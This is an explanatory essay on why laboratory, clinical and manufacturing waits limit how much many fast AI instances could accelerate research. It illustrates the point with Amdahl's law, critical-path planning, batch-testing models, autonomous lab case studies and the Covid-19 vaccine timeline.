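# Waiting on the physical world: how experiment and operation times limit what many AI instances can speed up

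## Why can't more workers shorten a wait?

Some steps in a project take about the same time however many people work on them. Cells in a dish divide at their own pace, a clinical trial has to follow its patients for months or years, and a factory makes nothing until builders have finished it. Such waits affect how quickly many fast artificial intelligence (AI) systems could change the physical world. A company can run many copies of one AI model at once, called *instances*, and each may read, write and reason many times faster than a person. Forecasts of what these instances could do depend heavily on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting. The measure that matters is *wall-clock time*, the time that passes from start to finish, however fast or numerous the workers are.

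Project planners and computer designers worked out most of the useful concepts for this problem between the 1950s and the 1980s, and their arithmetic applies to AI instances with little change.

### Latency and throughput

*Latency* is the time between starting one experiment or operation and having its result. *Throughput* is how many experiments or products a laboratory or factory finishes per unit of time. Suppose a laboratory grows one cell culture at a time, and each takes three weeks. With a thousand AI instances, and enough incubators and robot arms for them all, it could start a thousand cultures at once. Throughput would rise a thousandfold, but latency would still be three weeks, because growing more cultures doesn't make each one grow faster.

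Automated laboratories already face this limit. According to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), robots speed up liquid handling and data collection, but cells have a maximum growth rate under given conditions, and automation cannot bypass the speeds at which enzymes work and proteins fold.

Extra capacity can shorten some delays. If an experiment spends two months in a queue for a machine and then three weeks running, more machines would remove most of the two months. Something like a queue seems to be forming in science now. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech in which 637 American and British researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, while a large share of them also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Why AI is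 speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) similarly concludes from the same study that AI helps less with lab work. Money and equipment can shrink a backlog because it is a shortage of throughput, but they do much less to shorten the three weeks an experiment takes to run.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that workers and months are interchangeable only when a manager can divide a task among people who need not talk to each other, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. At the other extreme, bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are involved. Much of software falls in between, since debugging goes step by step and every added worker has to coordinate with the others. Because *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, four workers have six pairs to keep in agreement and a thousand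 have 499,500. Brooks concluded that the number of months a project needs depends on its sequence of steps, and that the number of people who can usefully join it depends on how many independent subtasks it has.

### Serial dependency and the critical path

Two steps have a *serial dependency* when the second cannot start until the result of the first is available. Most projects contain many serial dependencies, along with steps that can run in parallel. The *critical path* is the longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets the project's shortest possible duration.

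Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, showed how to find it. They developed the method from work at the chemical company du Pont. The planner draws each job as an arrow, with arrows meeting at points called events. The earliest time for an event comes from looking at every job that ends there, adding its duration to the earliest time of the event where it began, and keeping the largest sum:

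t(j) = max over i of [ t(i) + y(i, j) ]

Here y(i, j) is the duration of the job leading from event i to event j, and the project begins at time zero.

In a small drug project, designing a molecule might take one week, making it two and testing it in cells three, with each step depending on the one before. While this happens, programmers spend four weeks writing software to analyse the results. The analysis takes a week and needs both the software, which is ready after four weeks, and the test data, which arrive after six, so the project ends after seven weeks. If ten more programmers cut the software work to one week, the project still takes seven weeks because the analysis has to wait for the data. *Linear programming*, an article from the Project Management Institute, gives the general rule that shortening an activity off the critical path does not shorten the project.

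In their 1959 method, Kelley and Walker counted the delivery of materials or the authorisation of funds as a job, so a pure wait gets an arrow like any other job. They also gave every job a "crash duration", the shortest time it could take with extra people, better equipment or longer hours. For a fast AI workforce, the crash duration of a thinking job is close to zero, while that of a cell test may hardly change. This difference can change which jobs are on the critical path. If the software in the drug project had needed eight weeks, it would have been the critical job and the project would have taken nine weeks. With fast AI doing the design, programming and analysis, the total falls to about five weeks, all spent making and testing the molecule.

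### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing gives the size of the effect. In the 1960s engineers disagreed over whether to build faster single processors or link many together. Amdahl defended the single processor in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). About 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to be inherently sequential. Amdahl thought designers might halve it but were highly unlikely to reduce it to a third of its size. He concluded that parallel machines would run at most five to seven times as fast as sequential ones, however many processors they had.

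Amdahl made the argument in words. Later writers turned it into what is now Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole job, p is the fraction of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that fraction becomes. If the job originally took one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s. As s grows, S approaches a limit of 1/(1 − p).

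Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 70 weeks of thinking and 30 weeks of waiting that don't overlap. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes 0.07 weeks, or about half a day, but the waiting still takes 30 weeks. The whole project now takes 30.07 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.3 times.

| Speed of thinking | Total with 30 weeks of waiting | Total with 15 weeks of waiting |
|---|---|---|
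| Human speed | 100 weeks | 85 weeks |
| 10 times faster | 37 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 100 times faster | 30.7 weeks | 15.7 weeks |
| 1,000 times faster | 30.07 weeks | 15.07 weeks |

The first tenfold gain saves 63 weeks, but the next hundredfold gain saves just under seven. Halving the project's waits would save more than twice as much as that second gain.

Even writers who expect a great deal from superhuman AI accept this arithmetic. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of riding on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. (Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue that hard thinking can often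 replace the slow test altogether.)

Amdahl's law also describes teams of AI agents fairly well. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five agents on sets of twenty small programming tasks. In one version, eighteen of the tasks were independent of each other; in another, ten formed a chain; in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. With five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. The mostly independent tasks gained the most from added agents, and the most serial ones gained almost nothing. Even on the mostly independent tasks, the speed-up was only about 2.2, significantly below the limit, though the shortfall was not significant for one of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, when considered alone. The teams were tiny, the coding jobs were short,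 and nothing in the experiment had to grow or be built. The experiment is evidence that dependencies between tasks limit AI agents as they limit processors, but it doesn't show what share of laboratory time is spent waiting.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs. In a well-known reply, the computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that speed-up should be measured on a problem that grows with the machine. If 30 per cent of the running time on a 1,000-processor machine is serial and the rest is fully parallel, the machine does about 700 times as much work in that time as one processor could. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents. In its model, agents let people tackle more routine problems in the same time, but don't finish a fixed problem much faster. This increase in throughput is useful to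 a company that wants a thousand drug candidates, but does little for a patient waiting for one particular trial to end. A sufficiently able AI might take over the serial part of the model, which is human judgement about unfamiliar matters, but physical waits would remain.

### The research loop and its three levers

Research rarely consists of one long wait. Usually it goes in *rounds*: researchers choose some experiments, run them, learn from the results and choose again. The experiments that run at the same time within a round form a *batch*. If every round needs the same amount of thinking and waiting, the total time is

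T = R × (thinking time / speed + waiting time)

where R is the number of rounds, thinking time is what a human team would need in each round, and speed is how many times faster the AI thinks. Split the 100-week project into ten rounds, each with seven weeks of thinking and three of waiting. At 1,000 times human speed T is 10 × (0.007 + 3), the same 30.07 weeks as before. The thinking term has all but vanished, and whatever further acceleration there is must come from elsewhere. There are three levers.

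If larger batches or better-chosen experiments reduce the number of rounds from ten to five, the project takes about 15 weeks. Higher throughput can shorten the project in this way because a thousand simultaneous experiments may settle in one round what would take a small laboratory several. This works only to the extent that researchers can choose each experiment without first seeing the results of the others.

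Shortening each round also reduces the wait. If a quicker test gives the answer in one week instead of three, ten rounds take about ten weeks instead of thirty. A mathematician using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, has almost no wait because the work involves no physical process such as growing cells. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical fields may see more of the early acceleration from AI for this reason.

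**Overlapping rounds.** The formula, like Kelley and Walker's diagrams, assumes that each step ends before the next begins, but researchers can start the next step early by guessing the result. If they launch a new three-week experiment every week, ten experiments finish in about 12 weeks, but they must design most of them without the results of the previous two. In the American Covid-19 vaccine programme of 2020, companies likewise began industrial-scale production well before trials had shown that the vaccines were safe and effective. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US health department, states that this increased the financial risk but not the product risk. If a vaccine failed its trial, the money spent on making it would be lost.

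The gains from running fewer rounds and shortening each wait multiply. Five rounds with one-week waits take about five weeks instead of the original 100, a 20-fold speed-up, while faster thinking alone gave at most a 3.3-fold speed-up. How far rounds and waits can be cut in practice differs a good deal between a cell culture, a chip factory and a war.

### What a wait means to a fast mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Such a mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To that mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

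At that speed, a one-minute wait corresponds to about a week of thought, a one-day wait to roughly 27 years, and a three-week cell culture to about 575 years. The 70 weeks of thinking in the example project would take about 70 minutes, so the 30 weeks of waiting would make up nearly all of the project's length. An instance could use the waits to work on other problems or plan for every result the experiment might give, which would let the next round start at once and perhaps make it better, but the culture would still take three weeks. Bostrom recognized this problem, and *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to his book, mentions that a fast mind could partly avoid it by being very small or by living in a virtual world, where events happen faster.

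According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly objects that faster thought cannot speed up progress all that much because progress will soon run up against slower processes. Amdahl's law supports the claim that there is a limit, but the limit depends entirely on the share of time spent waiting. If waiting takes up 30 per cent of the original time, the maximum speedup is about 3.3 times; if it takes up one per cent, the maximum is 100 times, which few people would consider small. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the outside world has its own pace and still forecasts very rapid progress.

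### Decisive strategic advantage

This question matters especially in arguments about superhuman AI and power, because a developer with one capable system can run as many copies as its chips allow and quickly acquire a larger and faster workforce than any rival's. But the copies work in parallel, and the projects that would turn their labour into power over others involve waits that more workers can't remove. A new weapon has to be tested, a plant has to be built, and an opponent has to respond before anyone knows whether a plan has worked.

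A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a level of advantage that would let an AI achieve complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. The holder must be able, and politically willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. It must also have some way to counter the threat of nuclear retaliation, or its rivals could deter it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence will gain such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a state in this position could replace the present anarchy among states, in which none has authority over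 the rest, with a hierarchy.

Critics of the doctrine often cite physical delays. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes the objection that a "wonderweapon" may require slow and costly experiments as well as intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI would soon allow manufacturing fast enough to secure a decisive advantage.

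The delay matters because a lead is temporary. In the late 1940s only the United States had practical atomic weapons, and both countries knew its monopoly would last only until the Soviet programme caught up. An AI developer might have a six-month lead, or 26 weeks, and a plan that, like the example project, includes 30 weeks of waiting that none of the three levers can reduce. A rival's AI would then reach the same level about four weeks before the plan was complete.

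## What makes laboratory and clinical work slow, and which waits can be cut?

Laboratory and clinical work involves four main kinds of wait. Cells take time to grow, and chemicals take time to react. People and machines take time to handle samples, which often sit in a queue first. Researchers can't judge a treatment until enough patients in a trial have fallen ill, recovered or died. Funders, ethics boards and regulators take time to give permission. A remedy for one kind of wait often does nothing to shorten the others, so buying more incubators, for example, doesn't speed up ethics approval.

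Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that AI currently shortens almost none of these waits, but that institutions could shorten many of them, for example by funding a proposal within four weeks of its submission.

### Growth and reaction times

Cloning is one of the most common jobs in molecular biology. Researchers copy a piece of DNA, join it into a larger loop and put the loop into living cells that multiply it. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, estimates that this takes up to a week, since each step takes between several hours and a day. Most laboratories use the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, compared with about once a day for human cells. According to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*, the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* divides every 9.4 minutes in a rich medium,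 faster than any other harmless bacterium on record.

One cell needs about 30 doublings to become a billion, so these differences add up quickly:

| Cells | Doubling time | Time from one cell to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| *V. natriegens* | 9.4 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| *E. coli* | about 20 minutes | about 10 hours |
| Human cells | about a day | about 30 days |

In cloning, using a faster-growing bacterium can save more time than speeding up the lab work around it. Bacterial growth takes up to 90 per cent of the time in such routine work, according to *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium*. At that share, by Amdahl's law, a robot that did everything else instantly would make the work only 1.1 times as fast. Switching from *E. coli* to *V. natriegens* would make it about 1.9 times as fast with the same workers.

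*V. natriegens* can also go from added DNA to visible colonies within one working day. In *Efficient natural plasmid transformation of Vibrio natriegens enables zero-capital molecular biology*, researchers began adding DNA to the bacteria at 9 AM and spread them on plates at around 10. By 3:30 PM they could see tiny colonies, and an hour later they used one to start an overnight culture. *E. coli* colonies usually take a night to appear. McCarty suggests speeding up *E. coli*, either by trimming its genome so it has less DNA to copy or by selecting for faster growth over many generations. Doubling its growth rate might shorten an experiment by a day or two.

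Researchers have known about *V. natriegens* since the late 1950s, but for decades they used it mainly for teaching. According to *Is faster always better?*, interest grew noticeably only after 2016, when Weinstock and colleagues developed genetic tools and engineered strains for it. A faster organism is of little use without such tools and strains. Even then, it helps only where one bacterium can replace another, as in copying DNA or making a simple protein. Researchers studying human cells usually have to use human cells. Mouse studies can be slower still, because breeding animals with the right genes takes many months, and in some disease models the animals must then grow old before they yield useful results.

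Researchers can run some experiments without living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break cells open, keep the molecular machinery, and add DNA and chemicals so that the mixture makes protein. Scientists can measure results the same day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Cells still have to grow to supply the machinery, but a laboratory can prepare a large stock in advance and freeze it, so experiments don't have to wait for that growth.

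### Handling and queues

When a laboratory result takes several weeks, the biology may account for only a few days of that. Malina (2025), in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, complains that contract laboratories, which run experiments for other companies, can take days to quote a price, and that customers may have to send several emails to find out where their samples are. Some firms deliver results much sooner even though the biology is the same. One sequences a loop of DNA overnight for $15, and another tests whether new proteins bind to their targets and guarantees results within three weeks.

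Setting up equipment also causes delays, because most instruments can't communicate with each other. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes a common specification that lets AI agents operate many different instruments. Anthropic says it cuts the time needed to connect them from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run experiments on how cells or molecules respond to different doses about three times faster than before. The system can't yet control instruments that lack a programming interface, and the AI still makes odd mistakes. At the drug company Genentech, the AI model Claude attributed errors to software, and researchers had to guide it to the actual cause, which was foam in the samples.

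Failed experiments also take time, and finding out why they failed can be slow. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was disturbing a reaction.

AI may be making some queues longer. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of the scientists in the Google survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall points out that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its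 outputs.

If a laboratory has a backlog of 200 hypotheses and tests 50 a month, a new one added to the end waits four months. AI that produces more ideas lengthens the backlog unless testing speeds up as well. But a laboratory can test its most promising ideas first, so a long backlog doesn't necessarily delay those. The survey didn't measure how long any hypothesis waited.

So far scientists seem to use general AI models mostly away from the bench. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Even so, 98 per cent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

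### What autonomous laboratories have sped up

In an autonomous laboratory, an AI system chooses experiments and robots run them. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe one of the best-documented examples, a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The project aimed to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, and robots in Boston made the mixtures and measured how much of the protein each produced.

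The project went through six rounds in six months. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, and GPT-5 received the results of each round before designing the next. The first round used 146 plates, the second 32 and the last 128. In total, the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre.

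Most mixtures incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six incubations of that length take 5 to 7.5 days, so incubation took up only a small part of the six months. Robots also had to process dozens of plates in every round. Between rounds, people bought new ingredients, changed stock solutions that the machines dispensed badly, and improved the DNA and the cell extract.

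The first three rounds averaged about six weeks each, while the last three took two months in total, or about three weeks each. The usual incubation time stayed the same, so the saving must have come mainly from handling and preparation. The autonomous laboratory therefore shortened its rounds somewhat, but its main gain was in throughput. If the materials were ready and there were enough machines to run every plate at once, six rounds could in principle take only one to two weeks.

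It's hard to know how much of the result to credit to the AI. Before the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper describing the previous record, and the laboratory's operators had just improved its materials. Performance then jumped. No human team worked with the same robots for comparison. The record also applies to a single protein. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

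Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams at night, the robots may stop until a graduate student logs in remotely. The A-Lab also had to correct a 2023 paper that reported dozens of new materials, after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new. The drug company Recursion has also increased its throughput, and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week.

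Autonomous laboratories have succeeded mostly at narrow tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, one system took three rounds to find a DNA-copying enzyme variant that made 37 per cent fewer sequencing errors than a commercial enzyme. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* describes engineering whole cells as the next step. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who has built automated research systems, told Hall that automation becomes much harder when experiments involve animals.

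Blekhman reports that the start-up Capable announced a laboratory that can produce experimental data on an AI's drug design in 24 hours. To do this, Capable built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Almost all of these steps cut time spent in queues or waiting for permission. They don't speed up the biology, so the 24-hour loop works only for effects that appear within a day.

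### Waiting for enough outcomes

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives typical lengths of several months for Phase I, up to two years for Phase II and one to four years for Phase III. The last phase often takes longest because researchers have to wait for events they can't schedule, such as infections, fractures or deaths. The wait is roughly

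time = cases needed / (participants × incidence)

where incidence is the share of participants who have the event each year. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases and 1 per cent of its participants fall ill each year. With 15,000 participants it takes a year, and with 30,000 it takes six months. Researchers can also raise the incidence by choosing people at high risk or places where a disease is spreading. The formula leaves out the time it takes to recruit everyone, which can be long, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients in the world to double the enrolment.

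Enrolling more people in a trial makes rare side effects easier to detect, but it doesn't make delayed ones appear sooner. If a side effect occurs in one person in 10,000 within a week of treatment, a trial of 100,000 people will probably find it and a trial of 1,000 probably won't. If it appears five years after treatment, a trial of any size needs five years to find it. Similarly, researchers who vaccinate people in July can't know by December whether the protection lasts a year, however many people they enroll.

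Phase III trials for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026). Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, and they depend on falls as well as bone strength. A larger trial would record fractures faster, but a drug still needs time to strengthen bone before it can prevent many of them.

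Trials can finish sooner if they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about and changes earlier. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. Drug companies invest much more when they can use surrogates. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours.

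But a surrogate can mislead. In a four-year American trial published in 1990, fluoride made women's spines much denser but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures. Researchers therefore have to show that a surrogate predicts the real outcome, which usually takes data from many long trials. Showing this for bone density took 12 years. Teslo blames that mostly on companies keeping their trial data separate, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process, all of which people could change.

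### Permissions

How long researchers wait for permission usually depends on institutions, not on any natural process. Blekhman puts the time from submitting a successful grant proposal to receiving the money at 12 to 18 months. Ethics boards, animal-care committees and lawyers who negotiate data agreements can each add months. AI can help people write applications, but if everyone applies faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, the queue may grow.

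Changing the rules can save more time. In the United States, a Phase I trial typically needs approval from an ethics board and an application to the FDA. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval, after which the researchers notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. Teslo reports that Australian sites can begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones, although the figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry. Regulators spend some of their review time finding mistakes, so a shorter review may miss some.

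### The Covid-19 vaccine timeline

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case of governments and companies trying to shorten all four kinds of wait at once.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China release the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it |
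| 27 July | Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech begin their large trials |
| 9 and 16 November | Pfizer–BioNTech and then Moderna announce their first efficacy results |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 and 18 December | The United States authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and then Moderna's |

Designing Moderna's vaccine took two of the 342 days between the release of the SARS-CoV-2 genome and the vaccine's authorisation in the United States. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved those two days. The design was quick partly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which viral protein to use.

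Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps. Moderna began its large trial while it was still following volunteers in earlier ones, and Pfizer and BioNTech combined several phases into one continuous trial. European regulators started reviewing data in October, before the trials had finished. Companies made doses during the trials, before they knew whether the vaccines would be authorised, so trucks could leave Pfizer's Michigan plant two days after the American authorisation of 11 December.

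The trials still could not finish until enough people had caught Covid-19. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 volunteers, and their final analysis included 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Across both groups, participants caught the disease at a rate of nearly 4 per cent a year. At that rate, 40,000 people would produce 170 cases in about six weeks, and 80,000 would produce them in about three.

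Doubling the trial would probably not have sped up authorisation much, because the FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. The two doses were three weeks apart, so even if every volunteer had received the first on 27 July, the follow-up would have lasted until mid-October. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, so instant enrolment could have saved about five weeks.

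Some effects of the vaccines became clear only after authorisation. In the spring of 2021, once millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors noticed a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men and usually within days of the second dose. The trials had been too small to detect it. By that summer it was also clear that protection against infection was fading. A larger trial in 2020 might have found the heart inflammation, but it could not have detected the fading any sooner.

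### Would better drugs make trials a formality?

Only about 10 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. In an interview that Teslo quotes, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei speculated that trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, and might take one year.

Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers still have to recruit patients, give the drug time to act and wait for outcomes, however confident they are. Teslo's main example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so researchers can choose good drug candidates before any human trial. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases, but they still take three to five years. Only two candidates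 remain in late-stage development.

This is strong evidence that reliable candidates don't make trials short by themselves. It says less about drugs that are much more *effective*, and here Amodei has a better case than Teslo allows. A large effect shows up in fewer cases. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard approximation is

cases needed = 42 / (ln h)²

where h is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group, and 42 gives the trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance. A drug that cuts the risk by 30 per cent needs about 330 cases, while one that cuts it by 70 per cent needs about 29. With the same enrolment, the more effective drug could show its benefit in roughly a ninth of the time. Trials can already stop early when an interim analysis finds an overwhelming benefit, as Teslo notes, though Teslo doesn't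 regard this as a general solution.

Better candidates would also reduce the number of rounds of testing. If a company tested drugs one after another and each had a 10 per cent chance of success, it would need ten attempts on average, compared with two if the chance were 50 per cent. The saving is smaller when companies test several drugs at once, but years of failed trials are a major reason some diseases still lack good treatments.

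Developing such drugs may itself depend on trials. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which predict human responses imperfectly. Teslo argues that these systems will need much more data from small, early human trials before they can make near-certain predictions. Those trials are fairly quick, so more could run soon, especially under rules like Australia's. *Virtual cells*, computer models that would simulate a living cell, might replace some of the earlier laboratory work, but they also need real data.

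Amodei's one-year figure seems plausible for a very effective drug against a disease that progresses quickly, such as an aggressive cancer, if patients are easy to recruit and regulators accept short follow-up. It is much less plausible for a drug against ageing. Without a surrogate endpoint they could trust, researchers would have to follow many people for decades to show that such a drug lengthens healthy life.

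## When can many experiments at once replace experiments in sequence?

Running a thousand experiments at once shortens a project only if the results let researchers skip some later rounds. How many they can skip depends on how much they need to know before choosing each experiment. One large batch can replace dozens of rounds in some searches, while in others a thousandfold increase in capacity saves almost none.

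### Searching an ordered range

Suppose researchers want to know, to six decimal places, the concentration between 0 and 1 at which a chemical starts to kill cells. There are a million possible answers, and each test shows whether the threshold lies above or below the concentration tested. If they run one test at a time, starting in the middle, they can halve the remaining range with each test and need 20 rounds. With nine tests per round, they can try 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 to find the first decimal place. Each further round adds a digit, so they need six rounds. With 999 tests per round, they get three digits at a time and need only two rounds.

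In general, *k* tests divide the range into *k* + 1 parts, so finding one answer among *N* takes

rounds = log N / log(k + 1)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time with three-week rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 weeks |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 18 weeks |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 9 weeks |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 6 weeks |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 3 weeks |

Going from one test per round to nine saves 42 weeks, while going from 999 to 999,999 saves three weeks. A laboratory has to roughly square the number of tests per round to halve the number of rounds.

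### One right answer among many

Many searches have no such order. If only one of 100 molecules works, a failed test rules out only the molecule tested, so researchers can test the molecules one by one, in batches or all at once. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out which plan is cheapest when tests and delays both cost money.

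In their model, exactly one of *N* candidates is right, and a test shows without error whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs c, and each round costs c_τ in delay, however many tests it contains. The designers test the likeliest candidates first and stop when they find the right one. The best number of batches is

n = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/c_τ)

rounded down, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of *N*. The designers should fill batch *i* until the chance that it contains the right candidate is

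p(i) = 1/n + (c_τ / cN) × ((n + 1)/2 − i)

With 100 equally likely candidates, c = 1 and c_τ = 10, n is 5 and the batches should have a 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent chance of containing the answer, so they hold 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 candidates. On average this search takes two rounds and 65 tests, at a total cost of 85. Testing one candidate at a time takes 50.5 rounds and 50.5 tests on average, at a total cost of 555.5, while testing all 100 at once costs 110. The batches need about 29 per cent more tests than testing one at a time but finish 25 times as fast. The batches get smaller because, with fewer candidates left, there is less future delay to avoid.

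If the delay cost stays at 10 and the price of a test changes, the best plan changes too:

| Cost of one test | Best plan | Average rounds | Average tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All 100 at once | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | Batches of 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 2 | 65 |
| 10 | 14 shrinking batches | About 5 | About 55 |
| 1,000 | One at a time | 50.5 | 50.5 |

Expensive tests favour working in sequence, because the search can stop before the remaining candidates are tested. If tests are slow, large batches become more attractive because every extra round adds another long wait. The best plan depends only on the ratio between the cost of waiting for a round and the cost of a test, so making the wait ten times as expensive has the same effect as making the test ten times cheaper.

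Loch and colleagues give the example of drug companies, whose chemists used to make and test perhaps five to ten compounds in each round. Once new methods made each compound far cheaper, companies began testing hundreds or thousands together. A car maker that destroys a prototype worth hundreds of thousands of dollars in every crash test has much more reason to wait for each result before running the next test. If tests become faster as well as cheaper, running them in sequence can become attractive again, since designers can learn from each result without losing much time.

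A developer with a large AI workforce would probably be willing to spend a lot to avoid delay, which favours large batches of experiments. But faster thinking doesn't by itself lower the cost of each mouse, patient or prototype.

### Noise and interacting parts

If a test's errors are random, researchers can run many copies of the test and average the results. Averaging sixteen copies reduces the typical error to a quarter, and all sixteen can run in one round because none depends on another's result. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that are the same in every copy.

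It is less clear whether noise should lead researchers to test more *different* candidates at once. In their 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues concluded that it should. Designers learn little from a noisy result, so they gain little by waiting for it before they choose the next test. But according to the abstract of the 2001 published version, also called *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, noise makes parallel testing less attractive. There is a reasonable argument for this too, since a test that provides half as much information is in effect twice as expensive, and expensive tests are better run in sequence. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the costs in each case.

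Large batches of noisy tests also produce false leads. If a laboratory screens 10,000 molecules and its test wrongly passes one per cent of them, it will get about 100 false hits alongside any real one and need a second round to tell them apart. The highest score may be partly luck. According to *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements*, a firm may even do best to launch a prototype that didn't get the best result.

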